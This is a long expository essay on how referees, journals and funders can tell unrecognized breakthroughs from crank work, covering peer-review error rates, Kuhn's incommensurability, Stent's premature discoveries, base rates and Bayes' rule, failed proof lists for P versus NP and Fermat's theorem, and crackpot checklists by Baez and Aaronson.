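# How to tell an unrecognized breakthrough from crank work when the judges lack the framework

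## The judge's problem and its two errors

Journals, funding agencies and universities regularly have to judge work that is presented as a major advance but that the people they consult cannot follow. Suppose a journal asks a specialist, the referee, whether to publish a 300-page manuscript whose author claims to settle a famous question that specialists have worked on for decades. The first hundred pages define new objects and establish small facts about them. The referee checks some of these facts and finds no error, but has no idea what the objects are for. Near the end, the author restates the famous question in terms of the new objects and answers it in a page and a half.

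Most manuscripts of this kind are wrong, and a very few matter a great deal. A judge is anyone who must decide whether such work deserves belief, publication, money or further study, and many judges are worse placed than the referee. The science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy*, says that strangers mailed him theories of everything for years. He threw them away because he had neither the time nor the means to find the flaws. He adds that he was no better able to check the mathematics of quantum electrodynamics, one of the best-supported theories in physics, which he accepted on the word of experts.

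### Four outcomes

The work is sound or unsound, and the judge accepts or rejects it.

| | The work is sound | The work is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts it | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| The judge rejects it | False rejection | Correct rejection |

A judge can accept work that is wrong (false acceptance) or reject work that is right (false rejection). Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi applied those names to unconventional claims in *The Perspective of Anomalistics*, where a Type I error is thinking that something special is happening when it is not, and a Type II error is missing it when it is.

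Real decisions fall into all four cells. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) followed 507 manuscripts that one medical journal received in a year, and counted how often other authors cited each in the three years after it was published, there or elsewhere. The journal published 73 papers that drew more citations than the group's average and 55 that drew fewer. Of those it did not publish, 92 beat the average in other journals, and 287 fell short of it or never appeared. By this measure the journal decided well in 71% of cases. But citations measure attention, not soundness, and the study scored every unpublished manuscript as zero, so a sound paper that every journal turned away would count as a correct rejection. False acceptances are generally easier to count than false rejections, because accepted papers are in print for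 anyone to criticize, while rejected ones may never appear.

Stricter judging reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A journal that printed nothing would never make a false acceptance, but it would reject every breakthrough it received. Grant committees face a milder version of this tradeoff. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding* examined 668 applications for research fellowships from the European Molecular Biology Organization, which approved 130 of them. The study classed 48 of the approvals as overestimates and 258 of the rejections as underestimates. When a committee can fund only one applicant in five, most of its mistakes will be rejections, however well it reads the files.

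### What makes work crank work

A heterodox claim conflicts with what the relevant experts accept, whether or not it is true. Crank work is heterodox work that is wrong and that its author does not correct when shown the errors. A judge needs to consider both the work's content and its author's conduct to tell crank work from similar work.

Unlike a crank, someone who commits fraud knows that the claim is false. Fraud also tends to look orthodox, whereas a crank usually defends a claim that goes against the hopes of the field. The biochemist Chris Miller, whom Brandeis University's *An Epistemology of Scientific Crackpottery* profiles, gives the example of Woo-Suk Hwang, who announced in 2004 and 2005 that his laboratory had made human stem cells by cloning. Hwang had invented the data, but many biologists hoped to see that result, and *Science* published it twice.

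Honest error is much more common than either. As an editor or referee, the logician Wilfrid Hodges received about two dozen papers that tried to refute Cantor's diagonal argument, a short proof that no list, even an endless one, can contain every real number. Given any list of decimals, one can write down a new decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second, and so on. In *An Editor Recalls Some Hopeless Papers* (1998), Hodges warns against assuming that anyone who attacks such a well-tested proof must be of unsound mind. He spoke to a few of the authors and found one or two "clearly at sea", but the others were as sane as anyone. Their mistakes were ordinary. One author, for instance, went from "every list misses some number" to "some number is missing from every list", which is the same mistake as concluding from "everything has a cause" that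 one thing causes everything. An author who sees the mistake and withdraws the paper has made an honest error, however odd the paper was.

Some heterodox work is right, and Miller calls the people who produce it heretic-heroes. His examples include Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who showed that a bacterium causes peptic ulcers when doctors blamed anxiety and excess acid. Miller says that heroes, like crackpots, are stubborn and ridiculed by their colleagues. He holds that no feature identifies a crackpot infallibly and that the clearest sign is a determined refusal to take in contrary evidence. This sign is reasonable, but a judge can use it only after finding out whether the contrary evidence is any good, which is most of the work of evaluating the claim.

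"Crank" is a risky word to use early because it partly describes how an author responds to correction, and nobody can correct work they haven't examined. The mathematician Underwood Dudley ran into this trouble when he applied the word to a 1974 article against Cantor by the engineer William Dilworth in his book *Mathematical Cranks* (1992). Dudley said that Dilworth had overlooked non-terminating decimals, and that the article read like the work of someone whose mind nothing would change. Dilworth sued for defamation, alleging that the article explicitly acknowledged the point Dudley accused him of missing, and that the label would make it even harder for an amateur to publish.

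The federal appeals court that heard the case did not decide who had read the article correctly. Posner (1996), in *William Dilworth, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Underwood Dudley*, ruled that calling a scholar a crank is a colourful way of disagreeing with the scholar's main idea, and that the remedy is to publish a rebuttal. The opinion also makes a small mistake by treating the difference between terminating and non-terminating decimals as the difference between rational and irrational numbers, although one third is rational and its decimal, 0.333…, never ends. Cantor's proof is correct and an attack on it fails, so nothing of value to mathematics was at stake. But the dispute went from an article to a label to a lawsuit without settling what the article had acknowledged, and an author labelled a crank still has that reputation when submitting the next manuscript, which may be better.

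### Lacking the framework

A framework is the set of concepts, methods and standards of evidence that a reader needs in order to follow a piece of work. A judge without it may read every sentence and still not know which steps are hard or what would count as a mistake.

The historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend made this difficulty famous in 1962 as incommensurability, the lack of a common measure between scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains that, for Kuhn, people on either side of a scientific revolution differ in their concepts, the problems they expect a theory to solve, and their standards for a solution. Newton's mechanics was widely rejected at first because Newton did not explain why bodies attract one another, an explanation that followers of Aristotle and Descartes required of any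 mechanics. Newton's successors dropped the requirement, and physicists took the question up again only with general relativity.

Concepts cause a subtler kind of trouble. In Ptolemy's astronomy the planets are bodies that circle the earth, so the sun is a planet and the earth is not. A Ptolemaic referee would have found the sentence "planets orbit the sun" incoherent, since it has the sun going round itself. The sentence makes sense only to a reader who replaces the old meaning of "planet" with the Copernican one. Some writers whose papers reached Hodges also used a familiar term in a new sense. They wanted to count as natural numbers certain objects with infinitely many digits to the left, and in that sense there are as many natural numbers as real ones. Hodges wrote back that they were right about natural numbers in their sense, but that the phrase already had a different meaning.

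The two cases look alike on the page. Each author gives an established word a new sense and asserts something that every expert knows to be absurd in the old sense. Copernicus's new sense belonged to a better astronomy, while the new sense of "natural number" did not affect Cantor's theorem. The assertion alone doesn't show a judge which of these has happened, so the judge has to find out what the new concept can do.

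The judge's position looks worse the more strongly one reads Kuhn and Feyerabend. On the strong reading, rival theories share neither content nor standards, so nobody can compare them on rational grounds. Feyerabend wrote that incommensurable theories may have no comparable consequences. Howard Sankey's *Incommensurability* (2006) collects the main objections. Dudley Shapere doubted whether two such theories could even be rivals, and Donald Davidson remarked that Kuhn describes the ideas of the past perfectly well in modern language. Israel Scheffler argued that two theories can contradict each other as long as their terms refer to the same things, even if the terms differ in meaning. That reply covers many cases, but not "planet", because the set of things the word refers to also changed.

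On the moderate reading, translation fails only for a cluster of terms that the theory defines together, and people can still understand terms they cannot translate. Kuhn's *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) claims that it is impossible to define *all* the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's thesis was local from the start, though many readers took the 1983 version as a retreat from his 1962 position. Kuhn repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories are incomparable. In his later account, a person can learn the other theory as they would a second language and become bilingual. Even then, scientists may disagree because they weigh shared values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope differently.

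The moderate reading is more defensible, and under it a judge can still compare rival theories, because they share much of their vocabulary and many observations. Even Feyerabend, whose claims went further than Kuhn's, held that an experiment could decide between incommensurable theories. His example was the jittering of particles in a fluid, which Einstein had predicted from the existence of atoms.

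Kuhn came to the idea by being such a judge himself. As a graduate student in the 1940s, he found passages in Aristotle's physics that looked like nonsense. They made sense once he saw that the word translated as "motion" covered growth, decay and other kinds of change as well as change of position. He had kept trying because he could not believe that someone as extraordinary as Aristotle had written nonsense. Readers don't give an unknown author with a 300-page manuscript the same patience. Kuhn came to understand Aristotle's physics, but it is still mistaken about how bodies move, which shows that a framework can be coherent and learnable but wrong.

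### Premature discoveries

Sometimes judges understand a claim and still can do nothing with it. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. Kuhn's reader lacks a vocabulary that someone else already has, whereas the missing steps in Stent's cases do not exist yet, so no amount of study would supply them.

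Stent's main example is Oswald Avery, who showed in 1944 that DNA carries hereditary traits. Avery took an extract from bacteria that form a protective capsule and added it to a strain that had lost the ability to form one. Some of those bacteria regained the ability, and the active substance in the extract proved to be DNA. Geneticists discussed the work but could not build on it. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of twenty essayists gave it more than a passing mention. The obstacle was biologists' belief that DNA repeated the same four units in a fixed order, like starch, since such a monotonous molecule could not carry hereditary information. By 1950, however, Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the units vary between species. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found in 1952 that a virus infecting a bacterium sends in mostly DNA and leaves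 most of its protein outside, the effect on the field was immediate.

One of Stent's critics instead blamed the delay in Avery's case on his modesty, and writers on Gregor Mendel, whose discovery of the gene waited 35 years for recognition, often blame his remote monastery. Obscurity may explain part of Mendel's delay, but it doesn't explain Avery's well, since the people who failed to use his result had heard of it.

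Stent then applied the criterion to a claim of his own day. Around 1960, psychologists began to report that they had transferred memories from trained animals to untrained ones by injecting or feeding them an extract of the trained animals' tissue. Some proposed that nucleic acids or proteins stored the memory. The claim resembled the one in Avery's paper. In both cases, an extract passed a property from a donor to a recipient, the property supposedly resided in a large molecule, and nobody could say how the molecule could hold it. Avery had written that the chemical basis of the effect was undetermined. Yet Avery was right, and the memory experiments proved difficult to repeat. Stent called memory transfer premature "whether true or false", and few neurophysiologists bothered to check it. His criterion predicts how a scientific community will receive a claim, but not whether the claim is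 correct.

Stent nevertheless thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims, according to the publisher's account of *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (UC Press), a later volume on his thesis. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, took a similar view even though his own work had been neglected. Between 1914 and 1916 he published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. He had good experimental evidence, but the theory clashed with the new electrical picture of matter, and leading authorities found it ridiculous. Physical chemists rediscovered it only in the 1950s. Polanyi later considered this an unavoidable miscarriage of scientific method.

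His reason was the other error, accepting bad work. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argues that journals must refuse implausible work or "cranks, frauds and bunglers" will swamp them, and that science has to risk occasionally suppressing good work. He recalls an experiment that Lord Rayleigh, an eminent physicist, published in 1947, in which hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire seemed to release far more energy than theory allowed. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in it, but they did not believe it or think it worth repeating. As far as Polanyi could tell, they missed nothing. So the same habit of disregard that delayed chemists by decades in his own case served physicists well in Rayleigh's. His argument makes a good case for having some filter, but two anecdotes cannot establish that the filter of his day was as strict as it should have been.

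A judge who cannot tell a breakthrough from crank work by reading it can use other methods. Before opening the manuscript, the judge can estimate how likely it is to be sound from the base rate, the share of claims of that kind that are sound. Editors and readers can screen quickly by form, credentials and wording. In peer review, an editor consults people who know at least part of the framework. If the work yields a prediction or a product, the judge can test that without evaluating the theory. A judge can also learn the new framework, which takes months or years, or compare the arguments and past records of rival experts if there isn't time. Communities also have to choose how much evidence to demand and how much attention to give claims that will probably fail. People who oversee AI systems are now trying to adapt these methods to work they cannot fully understand.

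## How often rejected ideas turn out to be right

People whose work is rejected often reply that Galileo was laughed at too, and some rejected ideas do turn out to be right. The science writer Matt Ridley describes one case in a Wall Street Journal column. Daniel Shechtman claimed to have found quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats. His research group threw him out, and the chemist Linus Pauling said there were no quasicrystals, only "quasi-scientists". Shechtman later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

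Ridley guesses that 90% of great scientists start out as heretics, and that 90% of scientific heretics are talking nonsense. Both guesses can be right, because the first is a share of great scientists and the second is a share of heretics. People who make the Galileo argument confuse the chance that a great scientist was once a heretic with the chance that a heretic is a great scientist. Ridley compares this to a rule named after the paediatrician Roy Meadow, that two sudden infant deaths in a family are suspicious and three mean murder. The rule is based only on how unlikely two natural deaths in one family are, and leaves out that two murders are also unlikely.

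The astronomer Carl Sagan answered the Galileo argument by pointing out that people also laughed at Bozo the Clown. The physicist Ted Bunn quotes Sagan in *They laughed at Galileo* and also doubts that great scientists were usually ridiculed. Physicists took Einstein's ideas seriously almost at once, and the only modern case of a ridiculed genius Bunn could think of was Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents move. Bunn admitted to knowing almost nothing about that case, and a reader soon added the bacterial theory of ulcers. Bunn thinks almost no great scientists begin as heretics and another writer thinks nearly all do, but neither has counted the cases.

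### Bayes' rule

A judge who knows the base rate for a kind of claim can combine it with what the manuscript itself reveals. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. If 1 claim in 1,000 is sound, the odds that a claim is sound are 1 to 999. The judge then looks for a sign, meaning any feature that is more common in sound work than in unsound work. The likelihood ratio is the share of sound work that has the sign divided by the share of unsound work that has it. The rule is:

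odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of sound manuscripts have a certain sign and 5% of unsound ones do. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so the sign raises the odds that a manuscript is sound from 1:999 to 18:999, or about a 1.8% chance. More than 98% of the manuscripts with the sign are still unsound, because unsound manuscripts are so common that 5% of them far outnumber 90% of the sound ones.

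A second sign of the same strength multiplies the odds by 18 again, raising them to 324 to 999, a chance of about 24%. This step is valid only if the signs are independent among sound manuscripts and also among unsound ones, meaning that in each group, manuscripts with the first sign are no more or less likely to have the second. Signs often aren't independent. Correct terminology and an up-to-date bibliography, for example, may both come from reading the field's journals. A second sign that always accompanies the first doesn't change the odds. In a less extreme case, suppose that half of the unsound manuscripts with the first sign also have the second, instead of 5% of them. The second sign's likelihood ratio is then only 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8, and the chance rises to about 3%.

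The same calculation for a million imaginary manuscripts looks like this:

| Manuscripts | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| With the first sign | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| With a second, independent sign as well | 810 | about 2,500 | 24% |
| With a second, overlapping sign instead | 810 | about 25,000 | 3% |

If experts ridicule 90% of sound heterodox claims and 95% of unsound ones, the likelihood ratio is slightly below 1, so ridicule counts slightly against a claim. The Galileo argument, which treats ridicule as evidence that a claim is right, works only if experts ridicule sound heterodox claims more often than unsound ones.

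### Lists of vindicated heretics

The usual evidence that rejected ideas can turn out to be right is a list of discoverers whose colleagues resisted them. The sociologist Bernard Barber compiled an influential one in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*, published in *Science* in 1961. Earlier writers had paid more attention to resistance from churches and the public, and Barber wanted to explain why scientists themselves resist. He sorted historical cases by the source of the resistance, such as conflict with accepted theory, a preference for certain methods, religious belief, the discoverer's low standing, or rivalry between schools of thought.

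These cases show that scientists resist some discoveries, and they suggest why. They can't show how often this happens, because Barber selected discoveries that had met resistance. He warned that his cases did not prove that resistance is more common than acceptance.

Juan Miguel Campanario, a physicist who studies scientific publishing, collected cases from the discoverers' own accounts. His *Rejecting and Resisting Nobel Class Discoveries* (2009) covers 19 future Nobel laureates who met resistance from other scientists and 24 who had trouble with editors or referees over work that later won the prize. An earlier article, *Have Referees Rejected Some of the Most-Cited Articles of All Times?* (1996), comes closer to giving a rate. Campanario read 205 commentaries that scientists had written about their own extremely highly cited papers, and in 22 of them, about 11%, the scientist mentioned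 some difficulty in doing or publishing the work.

Campanario's 11% is far below Ridley's 90%, although some authors may have left out their rejections, and a heavily cited paper isn't necessarily heretical. The 11% is the share of successful papers that met resistance. To find the share of resisted papers that succeeded, Campanario would also have needed to count the papers that met resistance and then disappeared.

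Survivorship bias is the distortion that comes from studying only the cases that succeeded and were remembered. A list of resisted ideas that were later vindicated leaves out the ones that were wrong, so it makes resisted ideas look more likely to be right than they are. It also leaves out important ideas that colleagues accepted at once, which makes resistance look like the normal response to a discovery. But the list also omits sound ideas that nobody ever took up, so it undercounts false rejections.

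The bias can even affect which of a scientist's ideas a list includes. In *Fringe Theories*, the philosopher Laura Gradowski (2024) lists many ideas that scientists scorned and later accepted, from meteorites to tumour-causing viruses. She includes Fred Hoyle and Chandra Wickramasinghe's claim that the dust between the stars is partly organic, but not their claim that epidemics reach the earth from space, which biologists still reject. That second claim is the main thesis of *Diseases from Space*, the work she cites for the first.

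### Counts of failed claims

Estimating a base rate requires a count of all claims of a given kind, including the forgotten ones. A few people have kept such records, mostly for famous problems in mathematics.

The P versus NP question is whether two classes of problems are the same: P, the problems a computer can solve reasonably fast, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check reasonably fast. There is a million-dollar prize for the answer. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of papers that claimed to settle the question. Schneier (2008), in *P = NP?*, counted 43 papers on the list and advised readers to ignore all such proofs. By its last revision, Woeginger's list, *The P-versus-NP page* (2016), had 116 entries.

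None of the proofs on the list settles the question. Some are proofs that the classes are equal and others are proofs that they differ, so a reader can tell that many are wrong without opening any. One author is listed with a 2012 proof that they differ, a 2015 proof that they are equal and a 2016 proof that they differ. Several entries came out in journals or in conference proceedings from major publishers, so publication is weak evidence that a proof of this kind is correct.

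However, the list doesn't give a usable base rate. If the entries were independent draws from a large pool of claims in which 1 in 1,000 was sound, a run of 116 failures would happen about nine times in ten. Even if 1 in 40 were sound, it would happen about one time in twenty. More basically, the first accepted proof will close the question, so a list of attempts at an open question can't include an accepted proof.

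Fermat's last theorem, now proved, states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Paul Wolfskehl left 100,000 marks for the first person to prove it, and the academy of sciences in Göttingen announced the prize in 1908. According to a 1974 letter from F. Schlichting, the assistant then answering the entries, the academy registered 621 solutions in the first year and kept about three metres of correspondence, but nobody had counted the total (printed in Ribenboim, *The Early History of Fermat's Last Theorem*, 1979). Times Higher Education put the total at more than 5,000 manuscripts in 1997, when Andrew Wiles received the prize. Other attempts went straight into print. The historian Leo Corry, in *Fermat History*, reports that over a thousand false proofs were published between 1908 and 1912.

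As far as anyone knows, none of the people who mailed their proofs to Göttingen succeeded. The academy's rules excluded manuscripts written to enter the competition and allowed only work that had already appeared in journals or bookshops. Wiles, a professor at Princeton, published his proof in the ordinary way. Counting it as one success against 5,000 failures gives a base rate of about 0.02%, but that figure combines two different groups. The prize also affected the number of attempts, since many of these people would not have written without 100,000 marks on offer. Corry finds that it attracted some prominent mathematicians too.

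The base rate for angle trisection is zero because Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a straightedge and compass, as the Mathematical Association of America (2009) notes in a report on a talk by the mathematician Underwood Dudley. Dudley collected almost 200 attempted trisections, and his *Co dělat, když se objeví třetič* (1985), the Czech translation of a 1983 article, describes the people who produced them. One was a university president. Another had a statement from a mathematics professor who had checked the work carefully and found no error. Neither fact raised the odds that the construction was correct, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

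A file of work known to have failed can still show how often a sign appears in unsound work, but a likelihood ratio also requires its frequency in sound work. Long, solitary effort, for example, occurs in both. Many of Dudley's trisectors had pursued the problem for decades, and one retired official in Düsseldorf reported more than 12,000 hours of work over 40 years. According to Singh's *The Wolfskehl Prize*, Wiles had been obsessed with Fermat's theorem since the age of ten and made the crucial breakthroughs during eight years of secret work. A judge who knew only the trisectors' files might mistake such effort for the mark of a crank.

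### Choosing a reference class

A judge who received Wiles's manuscript could have compared it with several groups of earlier work. All of the proofs that amateurs had mailed to Göttingen were wrong. Most papers by respected number theorists hold up, but proofs of Fermat's theorem by respected mathematicians had a poor record. Ribenboim describes one that Gabriel Lamé presented in Paris in 1847, which wrongly assumed that certain complex numbers factor into primes in only one way. Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who said he was close to the same result, relied on the same assumption. According to Corry, Ferdinand Lindemann, already famous for a theorem about π, published four mistaken proofs between 1901 and 1909. *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, in Nautilus, recounts how Wiles's own proof was at one point in danger of failing.

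Every claim belongs to many classes with different base rates, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to start from. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The cases in a narrower class resemble the claim more closely, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only the claim itself.

The class in which judges place a paper can decide their verdict. Barber tells of a paper by Lord Rayleigh that reached the British Association for the Advancement of Science without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a "paradoxer", a Victorian word for a crank, but found merit in the same paper after learning who had written it.

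Replication studies give a rough figure for how often trained insiders are right. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* cites projects in which fewer than 40% of psychology findings and 46% of cancer biology findings held up when other scientists repeated the work. These were published findings, few of them heterodox, and one failed replication does not prove a finding false. If 40% of the claims in a class are sound, the sign from the worked example raises a claim's chance of being sound to 92%, whereas it raised the chance for a claim from the 1-in-1,000 class to only 1.8%. An insider's heterodox claim belongs somewhere between these two classes, and Lindemann's record suggests that on a famous problem it may be near the lower one.

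Outsiders who report an observation need less of the framework than those who propose a theory. Gradowski's examples include sailors' reports of seas glowing to the horizon, 235 of them between 1915 and 1993. People routinely dismissed the sightings as hallucinations until 2005, when researchers found support for them in old satellite images. The sailors could be right about the glow without knowing that bacteria produce it. But reports of bigfoot and flying saucers also rest on testimony, as Gradowski points out. No count exists of how often such witnesses are right.

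Better numbers exist for outsiders who offer testable solutions. Between 2001 and 2004, 26 drug and chemical companies posted 166 problems they had failed to solve on InnoCentive, a website open to scientists everywhere. Within six months the site's users had solved 30% of them, and users were more likely to succeed the further their expertise was from the problem's field. In one case a concrete engineer used vibration methods from construction to solve a problem with contaminated oil. However, the 30% is a share of problems, and the share of submitted solutions that worked may have been much lower. These outsiders were also mostly trained scientists, working on problems the companies had chosen.

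Theories of everything from outsiders are probably right less often than any other kind of rejected idea, though nobody seems to have measured how often. Such a theory replaces many well-tested results, and it fails if any of the replacements is wrong. Its author often doesn't know what those results are. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for the theories that strangers mailed to Horgan.

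Sorting people by their background is risky. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, advises against considering an author's credentials at all, partly because doing so has led to catastrophic mistakes in mathematics. He looks for warning signs in the argument instead. A judge who does use the author's background should treat the resulting assessment as a starting point and revise it based on the manuscript.

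### The case for tolerance

Gradowski thinks that scientists are too quick to dismiss what she calls fringe theories. In her account, a theory is fringe to the extent that the field's journals exclude it, that it emphasizes anomalies or reinterprets known data, and that it breaks scientific norms, such as having a plausible mechanism or a proponent with relevant training. These features do not make a theory false. Tolerating a theory means, at a minimum, not interfering with people who pursue it, and does not require believing it.

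Gradowski argues from historical cases that intolerance harms science by delaying discoveries. Scientists derided a series of theories that are now standard, and in each case research started late as a result. In 1879, for instance, the biologist August Weismann called the idea that birds sense the earth's magnetic field absurd, and an experiment with robins supported it only in 1966.

She knows that most fringe theories fail, but thinks that little follows from this, because a theory that scientists refuse to work on will probably fail whether or not it is true. She adds that most mainstream theories eventually fail too. Her first point has some force for theories that can't be tested without laboratories and collaborators, but much less for the proofs on Woeginger's list. Hostility can leave a correct proof unread, but it doesn't create mistakes, and critics found specific mistakes in several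 of the entries. One author found the problem in his own proof and announced that his method did not work.

*The genius of the amateur* makes a related argument that outsiders are less attached to a field's theories and more likely to take its anomalies seriously. Most of its evidence consists of successes. It mentions 18 winners of major prizes whose citations connect artificial intelligence with brain science, 14 of whom had at least some training across disciplines, but gives no figure for people with similar training who won nothing. A journal editor would also regard many of its outsiders as insiders. Einstein had a physics degree, and Werner Heisenberg was an outsider only in being young.

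Its best evidence is that when an eminent scientist dies, close collaborators publish less, other scientists publish more, and the newcomers' work becomes more likely to be highly cited. This suggests that powerful insiders keep out some good work. But these newcomers are working scientists, so their success is weak evidence about the people who wrote to Göttingen.

The strongest objection to Gradowski is that her proposal would take up experts' time. She argues that tolerance need not use more resources, because fringe researchers usually fund their own work and scientists would save the effort they now spend shaming them. That is plausible if tolerance only means leaving people alone, but she also wants scientists to work out the most charitable version of a fringe theory as a matter of due diligence. Dudley reports that in 1951 an 82-year-old trisector in Detroit sent his constructions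 to about 100 addresses, including Einstein's, and got more than 60 replies. In the worked example, a judge who read every manuscript with the first sign would read about 56 for each sound one. In *Debunking proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2009), a complexity theorist considers debunking a poor use of most experts' time, and expects anyone who has debunked a few proofs and argued with their authors to agree.

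Some experts still read attempted proofs that P = NP. Lipton's *In Praise of P=NP Proofs* (2014) rejects the general view that reading them is a complete waste of time, and says that he and his co-author Ken Regan have spent a good deal of time on them. Computational Complexity's *Has anything interesting ever come out of a claimed proof that P=NP* (2015) describes its writer's former hope that even a failed proof might contain an idea for speeding up some practical calculation.

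Such attention led to a real advance in the case of the first entry on Woeginger's list. In 1986 and 1987 Ted Swart claimed to have proved P = NP by turning a hard route-finding problem into a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. Swart's linear programs were symmetric, and in 1988 Mihalis Yannakakis responded by proving that any symmetric linear program for a closely related problem must be exponentially large, which ruled out the whole approach. According to Woeginger, Yannakakis's paper is the only one on the page that has appeared in a refereed journal, survived thorough checking by experts and won general acceptance.

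## Fast screening by form, credentials and wording

Ted Swart's failed proof led to a real theorem because an expert took its argument seriously. An institution that receives thousands of manuscripts can't do that for each one, so a screener first uses the manuscript's topic, author, format or wording to decide whether anyone should follow its argument.

### Refusing a whole topic

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine machines that supposedly ran forever, or solutions to three old geometry problems: doubling a cube, trisecting an angle and squaring a circle. Squaring a circle means constructing a square of exactly the same area with only a straightedge and compass. The Academy explained that in more than seventy years nobody who sent it a solution had understood the problem or its difficulties. It also hoped to stop people from ruining their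 families chasing rewards that did not exist.

The Academy relied on this record of failure because it had no proof that the problems were insoluble. Wantzel proved that trisecting the angle and doubling the cube were impossible only in 1837, and Lindemann's theorem about π ruled out squaring the circle in 1882. Physicists worked out the conservation of energy, which forbids perpetual motion, in the 1840s. The Academy was right in all four cases, but a record of failure can mislead. By 1912 the academy in Göttingen had an equally bad record with attempted proofs of Fermat's last theorem, and a permanent rule against examining any more would have excluded Wiles's proof.

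Patent offices give inventors a way to prove even a claim of perpetual motion. The United States Patent and Trademark Office doesn't ordinarily ask for a working model, but it does for perpetual motion, so its examiners don't have to find the flaw in the inventor's theory. Joseph Newman applied in 1979 for a patent on a device that he said put out more energy than it took in. When the dispute reached court, the judge ordered Newman to hand the device over, and in 1986 the National Bureau of Standards found that it put out less power than it took in. A device that really worked could pass this screen if its inventor could afford to build it.

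### Checklists

For topics that nobody has ruled out, some scientists use lists of warning signs. *The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, scores "potentially revolutionary contributions to physics". A theory starts at −5 points and gains 1 point for each statement that experts widely agree is false, 3 for each logical inconsistency, and 5 for each such statement the author keeps after careful correction. The heavier penalties are mostly for how authors talk about themselves and their critics. An author gets 10 points for opening with how long the work took, 20 for suggesting it deserves a Nobel Prize, and 40 for a comparison with Galileo or a complaint about a conspiracy. The heaviest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory but making no concrete testable predictions.

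One comparison with Galileo therefore adds more points than thirteen contradictions. The logician Greg Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, was pleased that inconsistency scores so low. An earlier version, printed in NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993), gave it only 2 points. The weights are partly a joke, but they have some logic. Every heterodox theory, right or wrong, contains statements that experts consider false, and Baez's starting credit covers the first five. Talk of conspiracies is probably much rarer in sound work than in crank work. These are guesses about likelihood ratios, though, since nobody seems to have scored a sample of papers that turned out to be right.

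In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), Scott Aaronson wanted to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. People had asked him about a preprint that claimed a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Aaronson had not read it. Three of his readers said it looked good, but the author, whom Aaronson describes as a serious mathematician, withdrew the claim after a bug turned up.

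The items on the two lists concern the author, the prose or the substance:

| | Baez | Aaronson |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Stresses long or solitary work; mentions having gone to school; complains of ridicule or conspiracy; invites comparison with Einstein or Galileo | None |
| The prose and format | Words in capitals; "Einstien"; new terms without proper definitions; praise of the theory in place of an explanation | No TeX; confident claims that turn vague by the end; pages of standard material; talk of practical or philosophical consequences |
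| The science or mathematics | False, empty or inconsistent statements; conflict with a real experiment; no testable predictions | Misunderstands the question; proves too much; contradicts a known impossibility result; has no new idea; ignores earlier work; uses methods too weak for the problem |

Some of the signs about authors would have counted against people who were right. Shechtman could truthfully have complained of ridicule, but Baez's index would have added 20 points to his score for doing so. Baez also gives 10 points for objecting that an established theory predicts correctly but offers no mechanism. Newton's early critics made that objection about gravity, and it was reasonable. Aaronson's list includes no signs about authors, though he admits that a famous name affects what he reads.

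His first sign concerns only format. He estimates that at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs come from authors who don't use TeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use. If 1 sound paper in 50 also lacked it, the likelihood ratio would be 0.02 ÷ 0.60, or 1/30, so lacking TeX would be strong evidence against a paper. But David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing, wrote breakthrough papers without TeX, and a reader named the topologist Cliff Taubes as another exception.

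The signs about mathematics are more informative but harder to apply, because even people who know the field can disagree about whether a paper shows them. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast way to determine whether any number is prime. One of Aaronson's readers argued that their paper, which is correct, shows three of the ten signs: it has no new idea, ignores earlier work and uses weak methods. Aaronson disagreed because he saw in it a big new idea, a reason nobody had tried that idea before, and a use of difficult results from number theory.

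A few signs can expose a specific mistake. A 3SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. Nobody knows a fast method for solving all such problems, and a proof that none exists would show that P and NP differ. When each condition offers only two alternatives, the problem is called 2SAT, and computers solve it quickly. A reader of Aaronson's post who reviews attempted proofs says they typically argue that there are exponentially many possible solutions and that ruling out each one takes some time. The same argument would imply that 2SAT is slow to solve, so it must be wrong. One author replied that the argument did not apply to 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast method.

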